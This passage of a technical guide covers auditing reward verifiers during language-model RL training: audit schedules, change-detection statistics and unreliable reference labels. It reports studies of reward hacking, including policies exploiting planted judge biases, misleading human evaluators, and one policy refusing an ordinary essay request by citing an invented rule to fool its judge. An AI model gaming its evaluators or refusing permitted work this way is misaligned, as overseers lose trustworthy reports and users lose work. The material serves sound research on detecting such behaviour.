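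Han and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the estimate's error is at most the best bound available from any window, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. The bound for each window is its sampling error plus the largest difference between the current error rate and any past error rate in the window. After a sudden change, the method is therefore nearly as accurate as if the developer had known when the change happened. With steady drift, it matches the best achievable rate without knowing δ, and the ideal window in their analysis scales as δ to the power −2/3, as in the formula above.

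The guarantee requires a stricter α than the table uses, about 0.0033 for 90% confidence over ten periods. With that α, the method would pool five periods in the example and estimate 18%. At two labels per step, a single period of 400 labels would also take 200 steps. A developer with so few labels can't count on this method to detect a change quickly.

In their experiments, Han and colleagues set α to 0.1 and dropped the second term of the sampling allowance, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those results. They used the method to choose among prediction models. The best fixed window was 64 weeks for estimating the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which changed slowly, and four months for predicting Dubai apartment prices, which changed abruptly. A 64-month window did much worse on apartment prices. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window on apartment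 prices but was less close on papers. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both datasets, although nobody could have known that in advance.

Dropping the second term is risky when labels are 0 or 1. If all the labels in a short window agree, their standard deviation is zero, so the sampling allowance is also zero and the method treats the window's estimate as exact. With two labels per step and an error rate of 10%, the two labels agree in 82% of steps. Developers should keep the term and use windows with many labels.

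The theory also assumes independent samples. Stored rollouts don't quite meet this condition, because the earlier ones helped train the policy that produced the later ones. Sampling one new answer per prompt comes closer to meeting it.

### The same prompts at every checkpoint

Often the developer mainly wants to know whether the verifier has become less accurate since the last checkpoint. Using the same prompts each time makes this comparison more precise, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for both their rubric judges' verdicts and their HealthBench scores, which came from the same 1,000 prompts every 50 steps.

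Suppose that the verifier wrongly accepts answers to 10% of 300 prompts at one checkpoint and 15% at the next. If the two checkpoints use different prompts, the increase of 5 points has a standard error of 2.7 points and could be due to chance. If they use the same prompts and the results at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, so the same increase is more than 2.5 standard errors.

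Pairing can also reveal relationships that don't show up in an overall average. Mahmoud and colleagues compared rubric scores with the number of incorrect claims in the answers. Across all prompts and checkpoints, higher scores did not go with more incorrect claims, because hard prompts had both lower scores and more errors. But when the group subtracted each prompt's own average, they found that incorrect claims tended to increase as training raised the score on a given prompt.

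Han and colleagues also compare two models by calculating the difference in error on each example and applying the adaptive window to these differences. A developer could compare two verifiers this way by running both on the same labelled answers. The method then depends on how much the differences vary, and they may vary far less than the errors themselves.

A fixed set of prompts can miss an exploit that works only on other prompts. If the set is unusually easy, every estimate will be wrong in the same direction. Adding some new prompts at each checkpoint helps detect both problems. The fixed set should stay out of training.

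### Answers that have just started to pass

A developer can detect some changes sooner by labelling answers that pass on prompts where the previous checkpoint's answer failed. With rubric judges, the equivalent is to label criteria that the judge newly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues focused on these criteria to separate the effects of recent training from what the starting policy already did.

Suppose that, on 1,000 fixed prompts, the verifier accepted 600 answers at the last checkpoint, and 5% of them were wrong. It now accepts 640, including 60 newly accepted answers, of which 24 are wrong. If 5% of the other 580 are wrong, the share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 5% to 8.3%. A random sample of 60 accepted answers would contain about five wrong ones, compared with three before, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Labelling the 60 newly accepted answers instead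 would find all 24 wrong answers among them.

These labels can't give the overall precision because they leave out the other 580 accepted answers. The policy has written new answers to those prompts too, and more of them may now be wrong. To estimate overall precision, the developer also needs to label a random sample of the 580 and weight the two groups by size. If 5% of that sample is wrong, the estimated share of wrong answers among all accepted answers is (24 + 29) ÷ 640, or 8.3%.

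The newly accepted group can also contain a high share of wrong answers when nothing has changed. Suppose one prompt passes 95% of the time with 5% of its accepted answers wrong, and another passes 2% of the time with 80% wrong. If the developer samples each prompt twice from the same policy, 27% of the answers that pass only the second time will be wrong, compared with 6.5% of all accepted answers. Answers to the easy prompt almost always pass both times, so they rarely count as new.

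This baseline also depends on acceptance rates. If the easy prompt passed only 60% of the time, the baseline would be 11%. So the share of errors among newly accepted answers can rise from 11% to 27% even if precision on each prompt stays the same. To separate this effect from drift, the developer can sample each checkpoint twice and measure the share of errors among answers that pass only the second time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the strong judge, the exploitation rate didn't trend upward even though the reward rose, so this effect alone probably doesn't explain the increase under the weak judge.

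### Using old labels after a repair

If an audit finds a flaw and the developer repairs the verifier mid-run, the old error rates no longer apply. The reference labels are still valid, so the developer can run the repaired verifier on the stored outputs and calculate new rates without collecting more labels.

Suppose an audit contains 200 accepted answers, 36 of them wrong. After a repair, the verifier rejects 30 of the wrong answers and 4 of the correct ones. It still accepts 166 answers, 160 of them correct, so precision on this group rises from 82% to 96%. If the developer used the same answers to design the repair, the 96% figure is probably too optimistic, and a separate set of labelled answers would give a fairer test.

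A sample that contains only accepted answers also can't test every repair. If the new verifier recognises more notations, it will accept answers that the old one rejected, and the developer will have no labels for them. Labelling some rejected answers from the beginning avoids this problem.

Storing outputs also lets the developer relabel them when the labelling rules change. As Zhang refined the rules for separating real bugs from faulty tests, the share of real bugs among the wrongly rewarded programs fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Zhang could apply each version of the rules to the same stored programs, and could not have corrected the earlier figures if the audit had kept only the labels.

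Re-scored outputs show how the repaired verifier handles answers from policies trained against the old one, but once training resumes, the policy begins to adapt to the repaired verifier. In the example, the six wrong answers that still pass could become more common, or the policy could find an exploit that appears in none of the stored answers. The drift measured before the repair is a poor guide to how quickly this will happen, because the policy now earns reward for different answers. The developer therefore needs to label outputs that the policy produces after the repair, even if the re-scored results look good.

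## Deciding when to audit again

An audit measures the verifier's error rates on the policy's answers at one point in training, and the developer has to decide how long to rely on the result. If the next audit comes too late, the verifier may reward wrong answers for hundreds of steps. Auditing too often uses up the labelling budget and raises the chance of a false alarm. The right interval depends mainly on when exploitation starts and how fast it spreads.

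### The cost of waiting

Suppose that 1% of the policy's answers exploit the verifier at one audit, and that the odds of an exploiting answer double every 10 steps. The odds start at 1:99, reach about 5.7:99 after 25 steps and 1,024:99 after 100. With 256 rollouts per step and a verifier that accepts every exploit, the delay has the following cost:

| Steps since the audit | Share of answers that exploit the verifier | Exploiting answers rewarded so far |
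|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 170 |
| 50 | 24% | 1,000 |
| 75 | 65% | 3,800 |
| 100 | 91% | 8,900 |

Waiting 100 steps instead of 50 lets through about nine times as many rewarded exploits.

Larger audits make up for only a little of this delay. To have a 95% chance of including at least one exploit, a random sample needs 299 answers when exploits make up 1% of answers, but only 54 when they make up 5%. With ten times as many labels per audit, the developer would find the exploit about 33 steps earlier. When growth is this fast, four audits of 150 labels, 25 steps apart, are much safer than one audit of 600 labels after 100 steps.

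A sample can include exploits without making them obvious. If 5% of answers already passed wrongly for other reasons, a sample of 150 labeled answers from step 25 would contain about eight ordinary errors and eight exploits. The developer should therefore read the wrong answers as well as count them, since exploits often resemble one another.

### When exploitation began in known runs

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the judge so they could measure when the model began to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a polite closing, self-praise or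 a fixed format.

The group dated the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed a threshold. One was the average bonus, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12. The other was the share of the highest-scoring answers that had the feature, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. They tried twelve combinations and took the most common result:

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over all thresholds | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
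|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means answers with the feature were more likely to earn a good score from the unbiased judge. Features with a lower ratio generally took longer to spread, which fits Egashira and colleagues' results on conditional advantage, but the run with the highest ratio had only the third-earliest onset. Calculating the ratio also requires reliable scores and a guess about which feature the judge favours, so developers can't yet use it to decide when to audit.

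The policy did not exploit the bias in two further runs, one with a polite closing on VerInstruct and the other with a fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find before training ended. Longer training might have changed the result.

The speed of exploitation varied even more than its starting point. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, the feature's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so its odds doubled about every 7 steps. In the VerInstruct format run, the rise from 20% to 30% took 140 steps. At that rate, the odds would double in about 180 steps. Only 66% of Qwen3-4B's answers met the format requirement when the group asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the format may have been harder to learn.

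Larger bonuses also led to earlier onset. In the HealthBench word run, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Changing the weight of one reward component can therefore make an audit schedule from an earlier run unsuitable.

### Comparing schedules

Suppose a developer can do ten audits in a run of 600 steps. They could space the audits evenly, one every 60 steps, or put more of them early, for example at steps 10, 16, 25, 39, 62, 97, 153, 242, 381 and 600.

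Another option is to audit whenever the KL divergence from the starting policy has grown by a fixed amount. If KL grows in proportion to the number of steps, this is the same as the fixed schedule. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and ten equal increments put the audits at steps 190, 268, 329, 379, 424, 465, 502, 537, 569 and 600.

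The table gives the number of steps from each known onset to the next audit. It includes the arithmetic checker whose false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50, and the mathematics judge whose reward diverged at about step 450.

| Onset (step) | Every 60 steps | Dense early | Equal KL increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 12 | 140 |
| 68 | 52 | 29 | 122 |
| 91 | 29 | 6 | 99 |
| 116 | 4 | 37 | 74 |
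| 301 | 59 | 80 | 28 |
| 450 | 30 | 150 | 15 |
| 460 | 20 | 140 | 5 |
| 478 | 2 | 122 | 24 |
| Average | 26 | 72 | 63 |

The fixed schedule has the lowest average delay, and its delay never exceeds 59 steps. The dense-early schedule does well on early onsets but leaves the policy unaudited for more than 200 steps near the end, when three of the eight exploits appeared. Equal KL increments are instead weak on early onsets here. The eight onsets come mostly from planted flaws, so they don't show how often natural exploits start early or late. Without that information, even spacing is the safest default because its longest gap is as short as ten audits allow. Moving one or two audits into the first 50 steps would protect against the fastest cases while adding little delay for later ones.

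The KL column depends heavily on the assumption of smooth growth. A new exploit makes KL grow faster, so the next audit comes sooner. For example, an exploit that starts at 1 in 100,000 answers adds about 0.4 nats by the time it makes up 5% of answers.

Even the fixed schedule is slow compared with the fastest exploits. If 20% of answers have the feature at onset and the odds double every 10 steps, half of them have it after 20 steps and 94% after 60. Keeping the delay below 20 steps would take 30 audits, three times the budget. A fourth kind of schedule is meant to avoid these extra audits by auditing only when an easily measured signal suggests that something has changed.

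### Cheap warning signals

A developer who waits for a jump in the reward before auditing again may catch exploitation late. Suppose exploits always pass and the verifier accepts 60% of other answers. As exploits grow from 1% to 5% of answers, the average reward rises by only about 2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3 points for an average over 256 rollouts. By the time exploits reach 24%, the reward has risen by about 9 points, but a rise of that size over 50 steps can look like ordinary learning. A developer who audits after every large rise will also audit many genuine improvements.

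KL divergence and effective sample size also change when the policy improves without exploiting the verifier, as effective sample size did for the better Wordle player. The false-positive rate can also rise sharply while KL divergence stays small. In the earlier selection example, it climbed from 51% to 84% while KL rose by only 0.42 nats. Averaging KL over tokens can make a new exploit almost impossible to see in the logs, because 0.4 nats spread over a 500-token answer is less than 0.001 per token. Effective sample size can also fail to reveal an exploit that is absent from the old sample.

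Disagreement with a second verifier is closer to what the developer wants to know than distance is, because it concerns verdicts. It works only if the second verifier rejects answers that use the exploit. If both verifiers share the weakness, they agree more as the exploit spreads. A second verifier can also become less useful as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They also report that, in one comparison, most of the answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong, so disagreements are a good place to look for errors even when the number of disagreements hasn't changed.

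**The self-internalization gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for rubric-based training that needs neither reference labels nor a second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The developer then calculates how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

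The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward over training (0.91–0.97). Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through, then levelled off or reversed, while under the strong judge it kept closing until the end. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in all four runs, so it gave no warning under the weak judge.

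The group checked two other explanations. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training under the weak judge, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain why the gap closed. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either. In medicine, length grew 4.1-fold under the weak judge and 2.8-fold under the strong one, but the gap reversed only under the weak judge.

The gap is more useful for choosing a checkpoint after training than for stopping an exploit early. A developer can recognise a peak only after several lower readings, and a peak that is off by 100 steps would be far too late for the fastest exploits. The high correlations are partly expected, since any two curves that rise through most of a run will correlate. In tests with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing it by training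 reward lost 0.45–1.81%. Each setting had only one training run.

The gap also does not measure the verifier's error rate. Under the strong judge, it kept narrowing even though the panel still rejected some of the newly credited criteria. A developer can reasonably audit earlier in response to any of these signals, but the absence of a warning is a poor reason to skip an audit.

### An agent that reads the training log

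Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent that looks for exploitation in stored rollouts. The agent is a language model that can read answers, calculate statistics and run Python code. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the unbiased score or the planted feature. In successful cases, it compared early, middle and late checkpoints, identified a suspicious feature, measured how common it was at different steps, and then searched more closely around the steps where it started to become more common.

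The group compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The errors in the table are the distances from the reference onset, added over the runs in which the method raised an alert:

| Method | Total error | Runs missed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps over 6 runs | 0 | $0.05 |
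| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps over 6 runs | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 steps over 6 runs | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 steps over 3 runs | 3 | $0.003 |

The VerInstruct format run accounts for 82 of the auditing agent's 120 steps of total error, though the agent's estimate for that run still fell within the range given by the different thresholds. In the other five runs, the agent was off by about 8 steps on average. Giving the simple monitor the training scores did not help. It still missed three runs, and its total error on the rest rose to 300 steps.

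These results come from logs of completed runs. The agent could see what the exploit looked like at full strength and then search backwards for when it began, which a developer can't do while the exploit is still rare. When the agent was allowed only a few tool calls, it often dated the onset close to the end of the run. In one development run with a different model, it compared only the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116.

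The comparison also covers only the six runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent costs about five cents a run, so a developer could afford to give it the latest log every few steps and label more answers when it finds a suspicious pattern. How useful these checks are depends on how often the agent raises an alert in a run without exploitation.

### False alarms from repeated audits

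Reference labels don't remove the problem of false alarms. Suppose that after each audit the developer tests whether a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, using a 5% false-alarm level. If nothing has changed and the audits are independent, 20 of them produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of the 20 audits uses a level of 0.25%. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most 5%, whether or not the audits are independent. The stricter level makes each audit less sensitive, so keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given change at one audit takes about 2.2 times as many labels as it would at the 5% level.

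The developer may not know in advance how many audits there will be. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes corrections for an unlimited number of tests. One sets the significance level of test i to 6δ/(π²i²), where δ is the total false-alarm probability. With δ at 5%, the level is 3% for the first audit and only 0.008% for the twentieth, so late changes are very hard to detect. Two other methods avoid this by combining evidence across audits.

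**CUSUM.** The cumulative sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score that rises with each wrong answer and falls with each correct one. The developer chooses an acceptable share of wrong answers, p₀, and a share that should cause an alarm, p₁. With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 15%, the method works as follows:

1. Start the score at zero and label accepted answers chosen at random.
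2. For each wrong answer, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 1.10.
3. For each correct answer, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is −0.11.
4. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 6.9, it takes an average of at least e^6.9, or about 1,000, labels to get a false alarm if the true share stays at 5%. If the share jumps to 15%, an alarm takes about 100 labels, which is 50 steps at two labels per step or 10 steps at ten labels per step. After a jump to 30%, it takes about 27 labels.

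Resetting the score at zero keeps a long period of good results from hiding a recent change. But CUSUM is slow to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. With these settings, the score tends to rise only when more than about 9% of accepted answers are wrong, so a rise from 5% to 8% could go unnoticed for a long time. The false-alarm figure also depends on p₀, so if the initial audit underestimates the normal share of errors, alarms will be more frequent than planned.

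**Confidence sequences.** An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value at the same time. The developer can therefore check it as often as desired. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than an acceptable amount. Applied to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, their procedure is:

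1. Choose the largest acceptable increase and the total false-alarm probability δ, and split δ between the initial audit and the later labels.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of wrong answers in the initial audit.
3. After each new label or batch, calculate a lower bound on the current share from a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the initial upper bound plus the acceptable increase.

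If the true increase never exceeds the acceptable amount, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however long the developer continues. Small or harmless changes in the policy don't count as violations. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas had a model read handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. All three changes were visible, but only the shifts consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm.

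The lower bound has to allow for the error rate changing during training. Some confidence sequences assume a constant average. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle drift with a version that estimates the average since monitoring began, so old results can delay an alarm. Suppose the initial upper bound is 7% and the acceptable increase is 5 points, so an alarm requires a lower bound above 12%. If 5% of the first 400 answers are wrong and the share then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 156 labels to reach 12%, and the lower bound takes longer.

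One remedy is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any test does. This removes the influence of old results but weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ labels before a false alarm. With a δ of 5%, that minimum average is only 20 labels, and raising it to 10,000 requires a δ of 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method whose expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in the error rate.

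Both methods need reference labels and treat them as correct. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or for only some outputs, but a labelling delay of 30 steps also delays the alarm by 30 steps. Their theory assumes independent observations, but rollouts from a single training run are only approximately independent. The labelled answers must also be a random sample. If the developer labels extra answers because a second verifier rejected them, the share of wrong answers in the sample will rise even when the policy hasn't changed. Labels from triggered audits should therefore stay out of the routine test, unless the developer weights them to match the full set of answers.

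### Regular updates and current practice

Developers updated reward models on a regular schedule before training with automatic verifiers became common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes updating both reward models and policies roughly every week with new human feedback. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes collecting human preferences in weekly batches. Meta used its latest chat models to produce the answers for comparison, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data.

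The new labels from these cycles also changed the reward model, so the cycles were more than audits. They ran on a calendar schedule, and the amount of training in a week can vary widely. They are a precedent for collecting fresh labels regularly, but they don't establish what interval would suit another run.

OpenAI's more recent statements concern the safety of the model being trained. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These reviews are timed by stage of development, but a verifier's errors can change within a single stage.

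OpenAI has also agreed to give outside assessors access to training checkpoints and data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the plans of two of the four organisations involved. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers and publish a report on training incentives. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs.

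## When the reference labels become less reliable too

The methods so far assume each reference label is correct, but the reference is a stronger model, a larger set of tests or a person, and each of these makes mistakes. If the reference misses more errors as the policy's answers change, the verifier can become much less precise while the audit results stay the same.

### A rise that the audit misses

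Suppose a developer labels 1,000 accepted answers early in training and another 1,000 later. The reference never rejects a correct answer, but it misses some wrong ones:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 1,000 | 100 | 230 |
| Share of them that the reference detects | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong answers detected | 70 | 69 |
| Wrong answers missed | 30 | 161 |
| Wrong share according to the audit | 7% | 7% |
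| True wrong share | 10% | 23% |

More labels of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around 7%. CUSUM and confidence sequences would almost certainly not signal a change either, because the rate of detected errors stays the same.

In general, let w be the true wrong share of accepted answers, d the share of those errors that the reference detects, and e the share of correct accepted answers that it rejects by mistake. Then

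wrong share in the audit = d × w + e × (1 − w)

A developer who knows the current values of d and e can solve for w, but outdated values can make the result wrong. Using the early detection rate of 70% gives a corrected estimate of 10% both times. The relevant d is also the detection rate on only those wrong answers that the training verifier accepted. These may be unusually convincing, so a detection rate measured on all wrong answers is probably too high.

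### Errors that are harder to spot

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well language models detect wrong answers without an answer key. They used 15 models both to answer and to verify 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 other questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, which is the drop mentioned earlier. The comparison covered only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, so a different choice of problems doesn't explain the drop.

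A reference with these detection rates could hide a fourfold increase in the share of wrong answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and the reference detects 68% of them, the audit result is 6.8%. The result is the same if 40% are wrong and the reference detects 17% of them.

Weaker models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while stronger ones can build a consistent argument on an early mistake. In a check that used a separate model as judge, surface-level errors became rarer as the answering models improved. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not checkpoints from one training run, which may change a policy far less than the step from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B. The task is also easier for a reference that has an answer key.

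Zhang found a similar pattern when language models judged MBPP programs without running them. Zhang measured how often a judge scored a random correct program above a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 89% on programs from the small trained policy but 62% on programs it wrote itself. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 79% and 64%. When the two models judged each other's programs, they scored between 59% and 64%, so the difficulty probably came from the programs rather than from judges favouring their own work.

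Human labels can deteriorate in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured evaluators' error rates on models' answers before and after training with human feedback. On question answering, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The evaluators' false-positive rate also rose substantially, which hides errors from an audit.

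### When training fools the reference judge

A policy can learn to fool a reference that never sets its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold" judge, which scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used those judges to set the reward for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. The gold judge scored the checkpoints' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

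Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. With the judges that scored immediately, the training reward approached its maximum while the gold judge's scores eventually fell, so the problem was visible in the reference scores. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly until roughly steps 700 to 1,000 and then rapidly.

When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused and cited an invented rule against writing essays. It then added an end-of-response marker and a note praising the refusal. The group inspected 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to catch it, but the judge still failed to.

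The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing part, the policy achieved a win rate of 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. The policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

The successful smaller judges had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the reasoning, the exploitation was again visible in the gold judge's scores. Imitating the reasoning may have given the training judge some of the gold judge's blind spots. An ordinary comparison of verdicts would have given little warning, because the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well whether it was trained with the reasoning (0.86) or without it (0.85), as measured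 by Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1.

This experiment used open-ended tasks with no answer key. On a mathematics problem, such a refusal would fail a simple comparison with the key. Gupta and Joshi describe protecting the reference from this kind of exploitation as an open problem.

### References that reject correct answers

A faulty reference can also make the verifier look worse than it is. As described earlier, Zhang found real bugs in fewer of the 2,821 programs that failed the extra MBPP+ tests each time the labelling rules improved. These programs made up 15.0% of all rewarded rollouts, so each revision changes the estimated wrong share:

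| Labelling rules | Share of the 2,821 with real bugs | Implied wrong share of rewarded programs |
|---|---|---|
| Count every failed extra test | 100% | 15.0% |
| First signed rules | 68.84% | 10.3% |
| Intermediate revision | 59.91% | 9.0% |
| Final rules | 47.57% | 7.1% |

Some extra tests used inputs that the task ruled out, and others expected a different convention. Comparing training runs did not reliably identify bad tests, because policies from all five seeds could fail by using the same wrong convention.

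The overstatement was fairly stable, with real bugs making up 49.1% of the failures in the first half of training and 46.0% in the second. The faulty tests therefore distorted the level of the error rate much more than its trend, and the earlier finding that errors did not grow still holds. Zhang examined only programs that had failed the extra tests, so the revisions could only lower the bug count, and wrong programs that passed both sets of tests remained undetected.

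Model judges also reject correct answers, especially on hard problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were judging. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections the researchers examined involved an error in the verifier's own solution. Giving the verifier a trustworthy answer key removes this source of error.

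### Why more judges add little

As noted earlier, nine model judges can carry only about two independent votes. That estimate comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the correct label. The formula for the panel's effective number of votes is

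effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel had 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula directly describes the variance of average errors only when the judges' error variances are equal.

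The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the error rates may not carry over to mathematics or code. But on RewardBench, a set of answer comparisons with fixed labels, the panel again had about two effective votes.

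Correlated errors can reduce the share of wrong answers that an audit detects. Suppose three judges each detect 30% of the wrong answers, and the developer counts an answer as wrong if any judge rejects it. If their errors are independent, the panel detects 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. If all three miss the same answers, the panel detects only 30%, the same as one judge. The number of judges alone doesn't show the developer which case applies. Shared mistakes bias two-verifier estimates for the same reason.

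Using judges from different model families makes their errors only somewhat less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.9. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but still only 2.6 effective votes.

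The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies learned to satisfy one judge on school mathematics problems without becoming more accurate, and judges from other families also accepted these errors. A reference from another family costs little more than one from the same family and may catch a weakness that only the training judge has. But even a panel of judges from three companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, needs checking against something other than a language model.

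### Checking the reference over time

Rerunning a verifier on stored outputs shows whether the verifier has changed. Similarly, relabelling a fixed set of early and late outputs with one procedure reveals changes in the reference, such as a new judge version, revised instructions or different annotators. Relabelling 200 outputs from each period takes 400 labels. But this check can't detect masked drift. In the opening example, both measurements already used the same procedure, and both gave 7%.

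The developer can mix the two sets in random order and remove the step numbers, so that labellers don't know which checkpoint wrote an answer. This takes almost no effort and prevents expectations about training from affecting the labels, although style may still reveal the checkpoint. Model judges need the same precaution. Zhang told two judges either that they had written a program or that another model had. This claim measurably shifted one judge's scores, but Zhang detected no effect on the other's.

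Masked drift becomes visible when the developer applies a better check to a random sample of answers that the reference passed. In the opening example, the reference passes 930 early answers, of which 30 are wrong, and 931 late answers, of which 161 are wrong. If a perfect check covers 100 answers from each group, it finds about 3 errors early and 17 late. The corrected late estimate is

0.069 + 0.931 × 0.173 = 23%

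with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The rise from 10% to 23% is then more than three standard errors, even though 1,000 ordinary labels at each checkpoint showed no change. If the reference also rejects correct answers, the developer needs to check a sample of its rejections too.

Ordinary labels replace fewer careful checks as they become less reliable. In the early audit, 1,000 ordinary labels and 100 careful checks are as informative as about 270 careful checks alone. In the late audit, the same combination is only as informative as about 140. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Audits therefore tend to need more careful checks as the policy approaches its judge's capability.

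For code, the careful check can be running the program on new tests. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this check, but it can miss errors on untested inputs. In other fields, the check usually requires an expert with an answer key and enough time to work through the solution. A quick human reading isn't enough, because trained models often misled human evaluators. Expert labels also need checking. Zhang twice tried to validate the labels on a sample before classifying the whole set. In the first attempt, 8 of 24 verdicts turned out to depend on properties of the tests, and in the second, 6 of 20 programs labelled as wrong had to be reclassified.

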